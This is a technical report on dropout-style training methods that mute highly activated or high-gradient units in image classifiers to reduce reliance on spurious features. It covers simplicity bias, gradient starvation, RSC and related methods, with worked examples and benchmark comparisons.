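# Suppressing the most activated or highest-gradient neurons in training to reduce reliance on spurious features

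## Why networks rely on shortcuts, and what dropout does

Neural networks trained to classify images often come to rely on one easy feature that happens to correlate with the right answer, and they fail when that correlation breaks. One family of training methods tries to prevent this by finding the parts of the network that its predictions depend on most during a training step and setting them to zero for that step. The network then has to predict from what remains.

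In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) illustrate the problem with a network that has to tell white swans from bears. A rule that uses only colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears. A rule that uses shape could be almost perfect, but it needs a more complicated boundary between the two classes. Colour is a spurious feature here because it correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it. A grass background in photographs of cows is another spurious feature. Shape is a core feature, which correlates with the label wherever people intend to use the classifier. A shortcut is a prediction rule that relies on a spurious feature. The dominant feature is the one the network relies on most at a given point in training, and it can be spurious or core.

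A network turns an image into a prediction through a series of layers, each of which outputs a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a unit, and its value for a given image is its activation. Training uses gradients, which are rates of change, to adjust the weights, the numbers that determine how each layer combines the outputs of the one before. The gradient of the loss (a measure of how wrong the predictions are) with respect to a weight determines the direction and size of the next adjustment. Gradients can also measure how much the network depends on a unit. A unit's gradient score is how much the correct class's output would change for a small change in that unit's activation. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimization (ERM), lowers the average loss over the training examples, regardless of whether the network does this by using colour or shape.

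### How one feature crowds out the others

A classifier with only two inputs is enough to show the mechanism. Let the label y be +1 for a swan and −1 for a bear. In every training image the colour input equals 2y and the shape input equals 0.5y. Both predict the label perfectly, and colour is easier only in the sense that its signal is four times as large. The classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. Its margin on an example is then

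m = 2 × (colour weight) + 0.5 × (shape weight),

which is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). With both weights at zero to begin with and a step size of 1, each step of gradient descent adds 2g to the colour weight and 0.5g to the shape weight, where g = 1/(1 + e^m) is the probability that the classifier still gives to the wrong answer.

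| Steps taken | Colour weight | Shape weight | g at the next step | Shape weight if colour is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.83 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 1.92 |

The first step takes g from 0.50 to 0.11, and colour accounts for nearly all of that drop. The shape weight then receives only a fraction of the correction it would have received alone, and after ten steps it is 0.46 instead of 1.92. This is called gradient starvation. An easy feature lowers the loss, which shrinks the remaining gradient, so slower features almost stop growing. Longer training does not restore the balance, because both updates contain the same g. The colour weight stays four times the shape weight, and colour supplies 94 percent of the margin. After ten steps, the classifier gives a bear as white as a swan a margin of −3.43,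 so it labels the bear a swan with 97 percent confidence.

Real networks are more complex than this, and starvation may only partly explain why they rely on shortcuts. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed in 2021 that starvation at the beginning of training may be why networks prefer simple features, at least when the weights hardly move from their starting values. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) describes the conditions of that account as hard to interpret, and proves a result for a network whose weights do move. The network has one hidden layer, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. In the data, a single cut on one input separates the classes, while the other inputs, however many there are, can separate them only with a more complicated boundary. Under some technical conditions, if training converges, the network's output depends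 only on the easy input. The hidden units end up as copies of just two, which weight that input with opposite signs.

### Simplicity bias

Researchers call the preference for the simplest available feature simplicity bias. In a demonstration that much later work cites, Shah and colleagues built data in which a feature's simplicity is measured by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible from that feature. Their simplest feature needs one piece, with positive examples on one side and negative examples on the other. In their complex features, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, so the boundary needs four or six pieces.

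Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network used by replacing a feature's value in each example with one drawn at random from the data, which destroys its link with the label. They then measured how well the network ranked positive examples above negative ones, on a scale where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The score fell to 0.5 when they randomized the simple feature, but stayed at 1.0 when they randomized every complex feature at once, which also left the network's raw outputs essentially the same. This held in a test with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, each of which predicted the label perfectly. The same kinds of network were able to learn the complex features, and reached 100 percent accuracy from them when the simple feature was removed from the data.

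The pattern also appeared in images. In one dataset, each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with zeros always paired with cars and ones with trucks. Four standard image networks ignored the photographs completely, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 percent accuracy when only the photographs distinguished the classes. Networks relied on a simple feature even when it was less accurate than the complex ones. Given a one-cut feature that was right 95 percent of the time and seven-band features that were always right, they used only the one-cut feature and stayed at about 95 percent test accuracy. An extensive search over training settings did not change this. In another experiment, the starting weights already solved the task through complex features, but further training still made the network rely on the simple one as well.

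These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only hypothesize that spurious features in real data do so much damage because they are simple. Their experiments also compare networks at the end of training, so they don't show how the competition between features develops during training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyzed that competition through a whole training run and proved its outcome. Each input in their model is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 when the first two numbers differ and −1 when they agree, a function called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label, so the core feature is the combination of the two. The third number is the spurious feature, and it equals the label in all but a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers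 are noise. The network has two layers and trains by ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights one batch of examples at a time.

In the first phase, both features grow geometrically in the weights, but the spurious one has a head start because each feature also receives a small constant push at every step, and the push on the core feature is weaker by a factor of roughly √d. By the end of this phase, the network predicts the third number. As in the colour-and-shape example, the network is then confident on the large majority of examples, where the third number agrees with the label, so those examples contribute little gradient. The growth of the core feature falls off exponentially as that confidence rises. As d increases, accuracy tends to 100 percent on examples that fit the shortcut and to zero on examples that break it, even though the network trains on enough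 examples, up to small factors, to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent.

The proof needs a nearly perfect correlation, with λ shrinking towards zero as d grows. When a fixed share of the examples breaks the link, the network can recover. It gets these exceptions wrong, so they keep a large share of the gradient and eventually weaken the spurious feature. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough λ, some units then learn XOR while a separate group keeps the spurious feature. This split is encouraging for any method that mutes units, because muting can remove a shortcut and spare the core feature only if different units carry them. Recovery is slow where exceptions are rare. For a single idealized unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive a core-feature growth rate of 2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ), which is about 0.40 when one example in ten breaks the link and 0.014 when one in a thousand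 does.

### Two kinds of shift

Whether a shortcut does harm depends on what changes between training and use. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. In a diversity shift, the test data contain features absent from the training data, or the reverse, as when a network trains on photos, art and cartoons and then classifies sketches. In a correlation shift, both datasets contain the same features but their link with the label differs, as when red digits mostly belong to one class in training and to the other in the test.

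The definitions concern only features z that do not determine the label. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the test data. Let S be the set of features that occur in only one of the two, and T the set of features that occur in both. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ over S of |p(z) − q(z)| dz

correlation shift = ½ ∫ over T of √(p(z) q(z)) × Σ over y of |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

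Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that rarely occur in one of the datasets. Ye and colleagues estimate the two shifts by training a network to tell training images from test images and comparing the distributions of the features it extracts.

This report refers to five image benchmarks. PACS contains 9,991 images in seven classes and four domains (photos, art, cartoons and sketches). VLCS also has several domains, and both datasets test domain generalization, in which a network trains on some domains and is tested on one it has never seen. Colored MNIST contains handwritten digits in red or green, and the link between colour and class changes at test time. CelebA has more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. The usual task is to predict hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature. In the version that Ye and colleagues use, one training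 set has 11,671 blond women and 462 blond men. NICO shows animals and vehicles in different surroundings. In Ye and colleagues' version, most pictures taken on snow show vehicles in the training set but animals in the test set.

PACS has an estimated diversity shift of 0.81 and no measurable correlation shift, while Colored MNIST has an estimated diversity shift of 0.00 and a correlation shift of 0.55. CelebA and NICO also mainly show correlation shift, at 0.29 and 0.24. A good score on PACS is therefore weak evidence that a network has stopped relying on a shortcut. Most of the methods that Ye and colleagues compared beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds of shift.

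### From random dropout to chosen units

Dropout, an established technique that dates from 2012, sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. Mori and Mignacco (2025) describe how it works in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*. At every training step, each hidden unit stays active with a fixed probability and otherwise outputs zero. At test time all the units are active, and rescaling the weights keeps the size of the output consistent. Early studies put the best probability of staying active between 0.5 and 0.8. The usual rationale is that dropout discourages co-adaptation, in which units are useful only in combination with particular other units. Because any of those other units may be missing, a unit reliably lowers the loss only when it is useful by itself, so the network should come to rely on many units.

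Mori and Mignacco confirm part of this in an exactly solvable model in which a small network learns to imitate a fixed one from noisy labels. Without dropout, two hidden units pick up much the same noise because they always train on the same examples. When each unit is active only 68 percent of the time, their errors are less alike and partly cancel, so the network predicts better even though each unit follows the true signal less closely. But if the probability of staying active falls below a critical value, the hidden units never specialize, and each keeps representing an equal mixture of everything there is to learn.

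Dropout can make a network rely on more units without making it rely on more features. If twenty units respond to colour and dropout removes each of them half the time, the chance that all twenty are dropped in the same step is about one in a million. Colour is therefore practically always available, and training puts little pressure on the network to learn shape. Shah and colleagues found that dropout had no effect on simplicity bias in their synthetic data, but they tested only rates of 5 and 10 percent. These are well below the usual range, so the result does not show what stronger dropout would do.

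The alternative is to choose which units to drop by how much the network depends on them. In the two-input classifier, muting colour after the tenth step would cut the margin from 3.89 to 0.23. This would raise the factor g from 0.02 to 0.44, making the next correction to the shape weight 22 times as large. In a deep network, nobody knows in advance which units carry colour, so dependence has to be measured during training. One possible measure is activation, on the assumption that the units with the largest values contribute most to the output. Another is the gradient score, which Representation Self-Challenging (RSC), a method from 2020, uses to pick the features it mutes. Both are meant to find the dominant feature, so if the network already relies on shape, the same procedure mutes shape.

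## Dropping the most strongly activated units

Park and Kwak introduced max-drop in 2016 as an early method that uses activation to choose which units to mute. They designed it for convolutional networks, which apply small filters at every position in an image. Each filter's outputs form a grid called a feature map, or channel, with large values where the filter's pattern occurs. Ordinary dropout works poorly on these grids. Li, Ma and colleagues (2022) explain in *A Survey on Dropout Methods and Experimental Verification in Recommendation* that neighbouring values are closely related, so removing scattered values at random does little to reduce the units' dependence on one another.

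### How Max-drop works

Max-drop finds the largest activations in a layer's feature maps in one of two ways. The feature-wise version takes the largest value within each filter's map, where the filter's pattern is clearest. The channel-wise version takes the largest value across all the maps at each image position. Max-drop then sets each of these maxima to zero with a fixed probability, which is 0.1 by default in the code that Park and Kwak released. The default window setting removes only the maximum itself, while a setting of 3 clears the 3 × 3 block centred on it. The code removes only single values or small blocks, although Li and colleagues summarize Max-drop in a table as dropping feature maps with high activations.

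The default settings mute very few units. A layer with 64 feature maps of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 units. Feature-wise Max-drop mutes about six of them per image on average, and channel-wise Max-drop mutes about 100. With a 3 × 3 window, the feature-wise version mutes fewer than 60. If half of a photograph is grass, a filter that responds to grass loses its strongest response one time in ten and keeps nearly all the others.

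Park and Kwak wanted to reduce overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They had observed that dropout in convolutional layers adds noise to the feature maps, which makes the network less sensitive to variation between images. Max-drop concentrates this noise on the strongest responses. They found it competitive with ordinary dropout and with spatial dropout, which removes whole feature maps at random.

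A method can reduce overfitting without making a network less reliant on shortcuts. A network that overfits does badly on new images from the same source as its training data. A network that recognizes cows by the grass does well on those images, because the cows in them are also on grass, and it fails only when the background changes.

### Larger doses of the same idea

*MaxDropout* (do Santos, Colombo and colleagues, 2020) replaces the single maximum with a threshold. At each training step, the method draws a rate at random between zero and a chosen limit, then mutes every unit whose activation is not below (1 − rate) times the layer's maximum. For a layer output `x` with no negative values, the core of the method takes two lines:

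```
rate = random.uniform(0, limit)
x = x * (x < (1 - rate) * x.max())
```

The same rate can drop different percentages of a layer's units, depending on their activations. At a rate of 0.3, a layer with activations 10, 6, 5 and 2 loses one unit, but a layer with activations 10, 9, 8 and 2 loses three.

MaxDropout barely improved on random dropout in tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of 60,000 small colour photographs each, in 10 and 100 classes. In a network that already used ordinary dropout, switching to MaxDropout lowered the error from 3.89 to 3.84 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 18.85 to 18.81 percent on CIFAR-100. The gain in another network, ResNet-18, depends on which baseline is used. MaxDropout's CIFAR-10 error of 4.66 percent was first compared with 5.17 percent without it, but *MaxDropoutV2* (do Santos, Roder and colleagues, 2022) reports a baseline of 4.72 percent.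 With that paper's baselines, the gain shrinks from 0.51 points to 0.06 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.57 points to 0.53 on CIFAR-100.

MaxDropoutV2 adds up the activations of all the feature maps at each image position and sets whole positions with high totals to zero. In a layer with 65,536 units, this takes 1,024 comparisons instead of one per unit. Training on CIFAR-10 took 29.8 seconds per epoch, compared with 32.8 for the original MaxDropout, and the error was almost the same at 4.63 percent. Neither version needs an extra pass through the network, because the activations are already available.

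Choosing units by activation made more difference in *SelectScale*, where Chen, Niu and colleagues (2020) ranked whole feature maps by their largest value. They first tested the ranking on a network trained without dropout. Removing the 6 percent of maps that their procedure selected almost disabled the network, while removing random maps raised the error much more slowly. Muting the selected maps during training was so disruptive that it was hard to tune, so they instead multiplied these maps by random factors that average 1, which disturbs them without always removing them.

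On CIFAR-100, this lowered one network's error from 20.99 to 18.52 percent. Applying random factors to all the maps gave 19.50 percent, so choosing the maps accounts for about one percentage point of the gain. Some of that may come from tuning, since the method has an extra setting and Chen and colleagues report the best results they found. Their motivation is also closer to the problem of shortcuts. They argue that a network stops learning from an image once it has found enough patterns to classify it, much as gradient starvation would predict, and that disturbing those patterns makes it learn others. But they measured only ordinary test accuracy, so their results cannot establish whether the additional patterns were core features.

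### Adversarial dropout

A large activation affects the prediction only if later layers give it weight. A unit with an activation of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 adds 1 to the next layer, while a unit with an activation of 2 and a weight of 3 adds 6. A method that drops the most activated units would drop the first unit, although the second contributes more. Two methods from 2017 and 2018 avoid this problem by measuring how units affect the prediction.

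In *Adversarial Dropout for Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning*, Park, Park and colleagues (2017) search for a small change to a dropout mask that harms the prediction as much as possible. A mask is a list with a 1 for each active unit and a 0 for each muted one. Training starts from a random mask s, as in ordinary dropout, and finds a second mask a close to it. The network then minimizes

loss(y, f(x, s)) + λ D[t, f(x, a)],

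where f(x, s) is the network's output for image x under mask s, y is the label, D measures how far an output is from a target t, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The mask a is the one that makes D[t, f(x, a)] as large as possible, subject to

‖s − a‖₂ ≤ δH.

H is the number of units in the layer, and δ limits how many entries of the mask can change. Without this limit, the search could turn off so many units that no useful signal gets through. In the supervised version, t is the correct label. In the "virtual" version, t is the network's own output under the random mask, so the method can also learn from images without labels.

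Trying every mask is impossible, because a layer of H units has 2^H of them. Park and colleagues instead estimate the effect of each unit with one gradient calculation. For a unit with activation h, the estimate is

J = h × ∂D/∂h,

calculated with no units muted. A negative J means that the unit brings the output closer to the target, so muting it should do harm. A positive J means that the unit pushes the output away from the target, so the search switches it back on if the random mask had muted it. The search makes these changes one at a time until it reaches the limit. The published pseudocode sorts the units from the smallest effect to the largest, but the goal of doing the most harm requires the opposite order, which Park and colleagues use in their own example with linear regression.

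In the colour-and-shape classifier after ten steps, J is about −0.073 for colour and −0.005 for shape when D is the logistic loss, so the search would mute colour first. This is the right choice for countering gradient starvation, but only because colour is the spurious feature in that example.

Each training step needs an extra forward and backward pass through the layers above the muted one to calculate J, then another forward pass with the new mask. This adds little computation when the muted layer is near the end of the network. In their tests on handwritten digits, Park and colleagues muted only the last hidden layer.

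The Π model, an earlier method, trains a network to give similar outputs under two random masks. Virtual adversarial dropout differs mainly by deliberately making one of the masks harmful. On CIFAR-10, this change lowered the error from 5.77 to 5.24 percent with all 50,000 labels, and from 12.62 to 11.32 percent with only 4,000. Park and colleagues wanted better accuracy on new images of the same kind, especially when labels are scarce. They did not test whether the networks relied less on spurious features.

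### Excitation Dropout

*Excitation Dropout* (Zunino, Bargal and colleagues, 2018) drops each unit with a probability that rises with the unit's contribution to the correct answer. It measures contributions with an existing technique, Excitation Backprop, which assigns a total of 1 to the correct class and passes it down through the network, so the contributions in each layer add up to 1. Each unit divides its share among the units below it in proportion to their activation times the connecting weight, and passes nothing through negative weights.

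For a unit with contribution c in a layer of N units, the probability of keeping it is

p = 1 − (1 − P)(N − 1)c / [((1 − P)N − 1)c + P],

where P is the probability of keeping a unit when all contribute equally. The formula is easy to misread because p is the probability of keeping the unit, not of dropping it. A unit that contributes nothing always stays, and a unit that supplies the entire prediction is always dropped. Between these extremes, the chance of being dropped rises with c but not in proportion to it. With ten units and P = 0.5, a unit that contributes 10 percent has a 50 percent chance of being dropped, and one that contributes 20 percent has a 69 percent chance.

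The rule is much more aggressive in wide layers. Suppose the twenty colour units from the earlier example, which random dropout almost never removes together, contribute equally to the prediction and no other units contribute. In a layer of 2,048 units, the size Zunino and colleagues used in their smaller network, Excitation Dropout would drop each colour unit with a probability of 0.99 and all twenty in about 83 percent of cases. The network would then have to rely on other units in that layer.

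Each training step takes a forward pass, a backward pass to find the contributions, a second forward pass from the muted layer onwards, and the usual backward pass to update the weights. Every image gets its own mask. In two networks with the muted layer near the end, a training step took about 24 percent longer than with standard dropout. If the muted layer were at the beginning, training could take twice as long.

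Zunino and colleagues also tested a simpler version, Activation Dropout, which replaces c with the unit's share of the layer's total activation. It needs no backward pass to score the units, but it saved little time, since a step still took 21 to 23 percent longer than with standard dropout. Its accuracy was between that of the other two methods on all four datasets, which include the object photographs of Caltech256 and the videos of human actions in UCF101:

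| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech256 | UCF101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dropout | 80.13% | 50.36% | 28.73% | 71.93% |
| Activation Dropout | 81.33% | 51.43% | 35.29% | 72.56% |
| Excitation Dropout | 81.94% | 52.04% | 35.77% | 73.23% |

These figures use a base rate of 50 percent for all three methods, which favors the new ones. Standard dropout did better at 75 percent, reaching 81.19 percent on CIFAR-10 and 32.51 percent on Caltech256. With each method at its best rate, Excitation Dropout's advantage falls from 1.8 to 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and from 7.0 to 4.3 points on Caltech256.

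Excitation Dropout spread predictions over more units. On CIFAR-100, the average number of active units in the layer where it was applied rose from 453 to 943, and the largest contribution of any unit fell from 1.1 to 0.5 percent. The networks were also more robust when Zunino and colleagues removed the most important units after training, which is useful for compressing a network. Neither result shows that the networks used more features, because the additional units could all respond to the same feature, such as grass.

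### Do shortcuts activate most strongly?

None of these methods was originally designed to address shortcuts, but later ones, such as DropTop, use high activation as a sign that a feature may be spurious. This relies partly on the assumption that the network depends most on the units with the largest activations. Chen and colleagues' experiment supports this assumption, since removing 6 percent of a network's maps nearly disabled it. The small gap between Activation Dropout and Excitation Dropout also supports it.

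The other assumption is that the features a network depends on most are spurious. Simplicity bias makes this plausible when the spurious feature is easier to learn than the core one. But a core feature can also be easy to learn, and its units may then have the largest activations. If a network already recognizes cows mainly by their shape, muting its most active units removes information about shape and encourages the network to use the grass behind the cows instead.

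*FocusedDropout for Convolutional Neural Network* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2021) is based on the opposite assumption, that high activations mark the object. Xie and colleagues looked at 9,392 images that a trained network had classified correctly and found that, within each class, the same one or two channels were nearly always the most active. They took these channels to represent the foreground object. Their method finds the channel with the highest average activation, keeps the positions where that channel is strongly active, and sets all other positions to zero in every channel. They apply it to 10 percent of training batches and increase weight decay, a penalty on large weights, in those batches.

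This also raised the accuracy of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 74.71 to 76.43 percent, while random dropout left it at 74.69 percent. The extra weight decay may explain part of the gain, and a channel that is always active for one class could be responding to a typical background instead of the object. But muting strong activations and keeping only strong activations both raised accuracy on the same kind of test, so the gain is not evidence that strong activations represent spurious features. Testing whether they do requires images in which the spurious feature no longer correlates with the label, such as cows on a beach.

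## Muting the features with the highest gradients

In *Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2020) designed RSC for domain generalization rather than for better accuracy on familiar kinds of images. They reasoned that the dominant features of the training images may not help on test images from a different distribution, so RSC mutes the features with the highest gradient scores at each training step.

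### One training step

RSC divides a network into a part that turns an image into features z, the output of the last convolutional layer, and a classifier that turns z into one output per class. In ResNet-18, the network used for most of the results below, z is a grid of 7 × 7 positions with 512 channels, or 25,088 units. The classifier averages each channel over the 49 positions, then computes each class's output as a weighted sum of the 512 averages, with separate weights for each class.

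A training step begins with an ordinary forward pass. RSC then calculates the gradient score of every unit,

g = ∂(output for the correct class) / ∂z.

This output is the raw score, before softmax turns the scores for all classes into probabilities. The threshold q is the (100 − p)th percentile of the values in g, where p is the drop percentage. The mask m is 0 for units with g ≥ q and 1 for the others, so a drop percentage of 33.3 mutes the third of the units with the highest values in g.

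The masked features go through the classifier in a second forward pass, and RSC calculates the loss from the new prediction:

loss(softmax(classifier(z × m)), y).

The gradient of this loss updates the weights of the whole network. RSC uses the earlier gradient, g, only to choose the mask. A muted unit passes no gradient back, so the image does not strengthen it in that step. RSC does not rescale the remaining features as dropout does, and it mutes nothing at test time.

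RSC mutes features in only some of the images in a batch. The algorithm printed in the RSC paper leaves out this part, but *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (Schmidt, 2021) describes it in detail. For each image, RSC compares the probability of the correct class before and after muting. It keeps the mask for the images whose probability fell most and restores all the features of the rest. The batch percentage sets how many images keep their masks.

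Suppose muting lowers the probability by 0.50, 0.30, 0.12, 0.05 and 0 in five images and raises it by 0.04 in a sixth. With a batch percentage of 33.3, the model trains on the first two images with muted features and on the other four normally. One sentence in Schmidt's account suggests that RSC instead restores the most affected images, but the formula beside it matches the description here.

The whole step takes about a dozen lines of code. In this sketch, `p` is the drop percentage, `b` is the batch percentage and `y` is the correct class:

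```
z = features(x)
out = classifier(z)
g = gradient(out[y], z)
if random() < 0.5:
    score = mean(g, over="channels")      # one score per position
else:
    score = mean(g, over="positions")     # one score per channel
mask = score < percentile(score, 100 - p)
lost = softmax(out)[y] - softmax(classifier(z * mask))[y]
lost = max(lost, 0)
mask[lost <= percentile(lost, 100 - b)] = 1
loss = cross_entropy(classifier(z * mask), y)
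update_weights(loss)
```

The first percentile compares scores within one image, and the second compares images within the batch.

### Muting positions or channels

The code chooses at random between two versions of RSC. The spatial version averages the gradients over the 512 channels to get one score for each of the 49 positions, then mutes the highest-scoring positions in every channel. With a drop percentage of 33.3, it mutes about 16 positions, each corresponding to a patch of roughly 32 × 32 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The channel version averages the gradients over the 49 positions to get one score per channel, then mutes about 171 channels across the whole image.

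These versions can remove different features. Suppose grass covers 30 of the 49 positions in a photograph of a cow. Even if the spatial version mutes only grass, about 14 grass positions remain, and the average over positions still contains a clear grass signal. The channel version can remove the grass signal from every position if all the channels that respond to grass are among the 171 it mutes. If the channels that respond to the cow's shape score higher, it mutes those instead.

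### What a high gradient score means

A unit can have a high gradient score and contribute nothing to the prediction. Take a layer of four units with activations (3, 1, 0.5, 0), and let the classifier's weights for the correct class be (0.2, 1.0, 0.8, 2.0). The output is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.4 + 0 = 2.0. Because the classifier is linear, the gradient score of each unit is its weight. Three ways of choosing one unit to mute give three different answers:

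| Score | Units 1 to 4 | Muted unit | Output after muting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3, 1, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1.4 |
| Gradient | 0.2, 1.0, 0.8, 2.0 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Activation × gradient | 0.6, 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 2 | 1.0 |

Only the product of activation and gradient identifies the unit that the current prediction depends on most. Unit 4 has the highest gradient, but its activation is zero, so muting it changes neither the output nor the weight update. With a linear classifier, the gradient score does not depend on how active a unit is.

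A unit's gradient and activation also depend on its scale, which doesn't affect the prediction. If unit 1 had an activation of 0.3 and a weight of 2.0, it would still contribute 0.6, but it would fall from first to third place by activation and rise from last to joint first by gradient.

RSC rarely mutes only inactive units in a step, because it mutes many units at once and some are usually active. The batch percentage also helps, since RSC restores the features if muting them leaves the probability of the correct class unchanged, as in the example.

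### Why the spatial version needs more than the gradient

In ResNet-18, the formula for the spatial version does not work as written. The output for class c is

output_c = bias_c + Σ over k of w_ck × (1/49) × Σ over i, j of z_ijk,

where z_ijk is the activation of channel k at row i and column j, and w_ck is the weight that connects the channel to the class. The gradient is therefore

∂output_c / ∂z_ijk = w_ck / 49.

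Neither i nor j appears on the right-hand side, so the gradient is the same at every position. Averaging it over the channels gives 49 identical scores. The threshold equals all of them, so muting every position that scores at or above it mutes the entire image, and muting only those that score above it mutes nothing.

One solution is to multiply the gradient by the activation before adding up the channels. The score of a position becomes

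(1/49) × Σ over k of w_ck × z_ijk,

which is exactly what that position contributes to the output. A patch of grass then scores highly if it activates channels with large weights for "cow".

According to Schmidt, the official code handled the problem in a different way that the paper does not mention. It averaged the gradients at the previous convolutional layer over the channels, then halved the width and height of the resulting map to fit the final grid. Those gradients can vary with position because they pass through later units, and inactive units block them. Activations therefore still affect the score, but only by determining which of those units are active.

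In the channel version, the activations do not appear in the gradient either, so a channel's score is just its class weight divided by 49. At any point in training, RSC therefore ranks the channels in the same order for every picture of a cow, whether on grass or on a beach. It mutes the third of the channels with the largest weights for "cow".

While those channels are muted, training on pictures of cows can increase the weights of the other channels but not those of the muted ones. The channel version should therefore tend to spread a class's weights more evenly, though it may still mute channels that are inactive in a particular picture. This applies to any network with average pooling and a single linear layer after the features. With several nonlinear layers after the features, the gradient also depends on the image.

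### Gradients compared with other choices

Huang and colleagues compared ways of choosing units on PACS, training on three of its domains and testing on the fourth. They report the alternatives at their best settings. The figures are averages over the four test domains:

| Muted units | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 79.94% |
| Random | 81.22% |
| Highest activation | 82.91% |
| Adversarial dropout | 83.07% |
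| Highest gradient (RSC) | 85.15% |

Muting features at random gains 1.28 points over the baseline, muting the most activated features gains 2.97, and muting those with the highest gradients, as RSC does, gains 5.21.

The result for adversarial dropout is surprising at first, because that method multiplies the activation by the gradient, which better estimates the effect of muting a unit. Muting the units with large weights may be more useful than muting the units behind the current prediction. But adversarial dropout also differs from RSC in other ways, including its second loss term.

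The gap between RSC and adversarial dropout may also be smaller than published. Schmidt ran the official RSC code five times for each test domain and got an average of 83.1 percent, two points below the published figure. The averages of the five runs ranged from 82.6 to 84.0 percent. Accuracy matched the paper almost exactly on sketches but was two to three points lower on photos, art and cartoons. An average of 83.1 percent is no better than the published result for adversarial dropout, so it is uncertain which method is more accurate.

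There is better evidence that choosing by gradient beats choosing at random. Michalkiewicz, Faraki and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Generalization Guided by Gradient Signal to Noise Ratio of Parameters*, made the same comparison using the official code and got 83.90 percent for RSC and 81.73 percent for its random version. This gap of 2.2 points also favors RSC, but it is smaller than the original 3.9. Like any result on PACS, it is weak evidence about reliance on shortcuts.

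### How much to mute, and where

Huang and colleagues chose the drop percentage using the spatial version of RSC, with muting in half of each batch. Accuracy was 82.0 percent when they muted two thirds of the positions, 82.9 percent at one half, 83.95 percent at one third and 83.2 percent at one fifth. Accuracy probably peaks in the middle because muting too little lets the dominant feature survive in the remaining units, while muting too much doesn't leave enough to recognize the object.

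They then kept the drop percentage at 33.3 and varied the batch percentage, which affected accuracy less. Accuracy was 83.95 percent with muting in half the images, 84.17 percent in a third and 83.78 percent in a quarter. Alternating between the spatial and channel versions raised accuracy from 84.17 to 85.15 percent. With both percentages at 33.3, RSC mutes a third of the features in a third of the images, or about 11 percent of all features in a batch.

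All the drop percentages beat the baseline, so RSC does not need a precise value to help on PACS. The best value is less certain, because accuracy varies by at most 0.4 points across the batch percentages but by up to 1.4 points across Schmidt's five runs with the same code. Huang and colleagues also chose these values by comparing accuracy on the test domains, which is impossible when images of the target kind are not yet available.

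The choice of layer made a larger difference. Huang and colleagues applied RSC with the same percentages to different groups of convolutional layers in ResNet-18. Accuracy was 81.33 percent when they muted features in the second-to-last group, 83.19 percent in the last two groups, and 85.15 percent in the last group alone. They suggest that muting high-level features helps the classifier train more effectively.

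### Ease of use

RSC is easy to add to an existing training program. It adds no weights, and the trained network runs exactly as it would after ordinary training. It uses the image labels that supervised training already requires, but does not require a record of which domain each image came from. Many other domain generalization methods do, so they can't be used when a dataset mixes images from unrecorded sources.

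RSC adds little computation because it reuses the features from the first forward pass and reruns only the classifier. In ResNet-18 on PACS, the classifier has about 3,600 weights, compared with about 11 million in the whole network. In *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that training on PACS took 25 minutes with RSC and 24 minutes with ERM, with times for all the methods ranging from 17 to 52 minutes. These timings are too rough to measure a difference of one minute, since invariant risk minimization took only 18 minutes even though it adds a penalty to the ordinary loss and so does more work per step than ERM. The similar times for RSC and ERM are still consistent with the small amount of extra computation in the algorithm.

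Tuning can take much longer than the extra computation. Michalkiewicz and colleagues point out that RSC adds several settings: whether to mute positions, channels or both, what percentage of images to affect in each batch, and what percentage of features to drop. The best drop percentage also depends on the dataset. Testing three values of each percentage with all three versions would take 27 training runs. At 25 minutes each, that is more than 11 hours for one test domain.

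Huang and colleagues also warn in the notes to their code that reproducing RSC's results requires the same software, hardware and random seed. For other set-ups, they recommend adjusting the parameters, and say that a larger batch and earlier stopping can solve the problem. To reduce this variation in results, they later added a curriculum to RSC that changes the muting as training proceeds.

### Choosing units by signal-to-noise ratio

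RSC looks at each image separately, so it can select a unit because of one unusually large gradient. The method that Michalkiewicz and colleagues introduced in 2023 selects units whose gradients are consistent across a batch. It scores them by their gradient signal-to-noise ratio,

r = (mean gradient)² / (variance of the gradient),

where the mean and variance are over the images in the batch, and the gradient is that of the loss. Suppose unit A has gradients of 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0 for four images, while unit B has gradients of 4, −3, 5 and −2. Both have a mean of 1, but A's ratio is 150 and B's is 0.06. A rule that picks the highest gradient in each image would choose B for the first and third images. The signal-to-noise ratio favours A for the whole batch.

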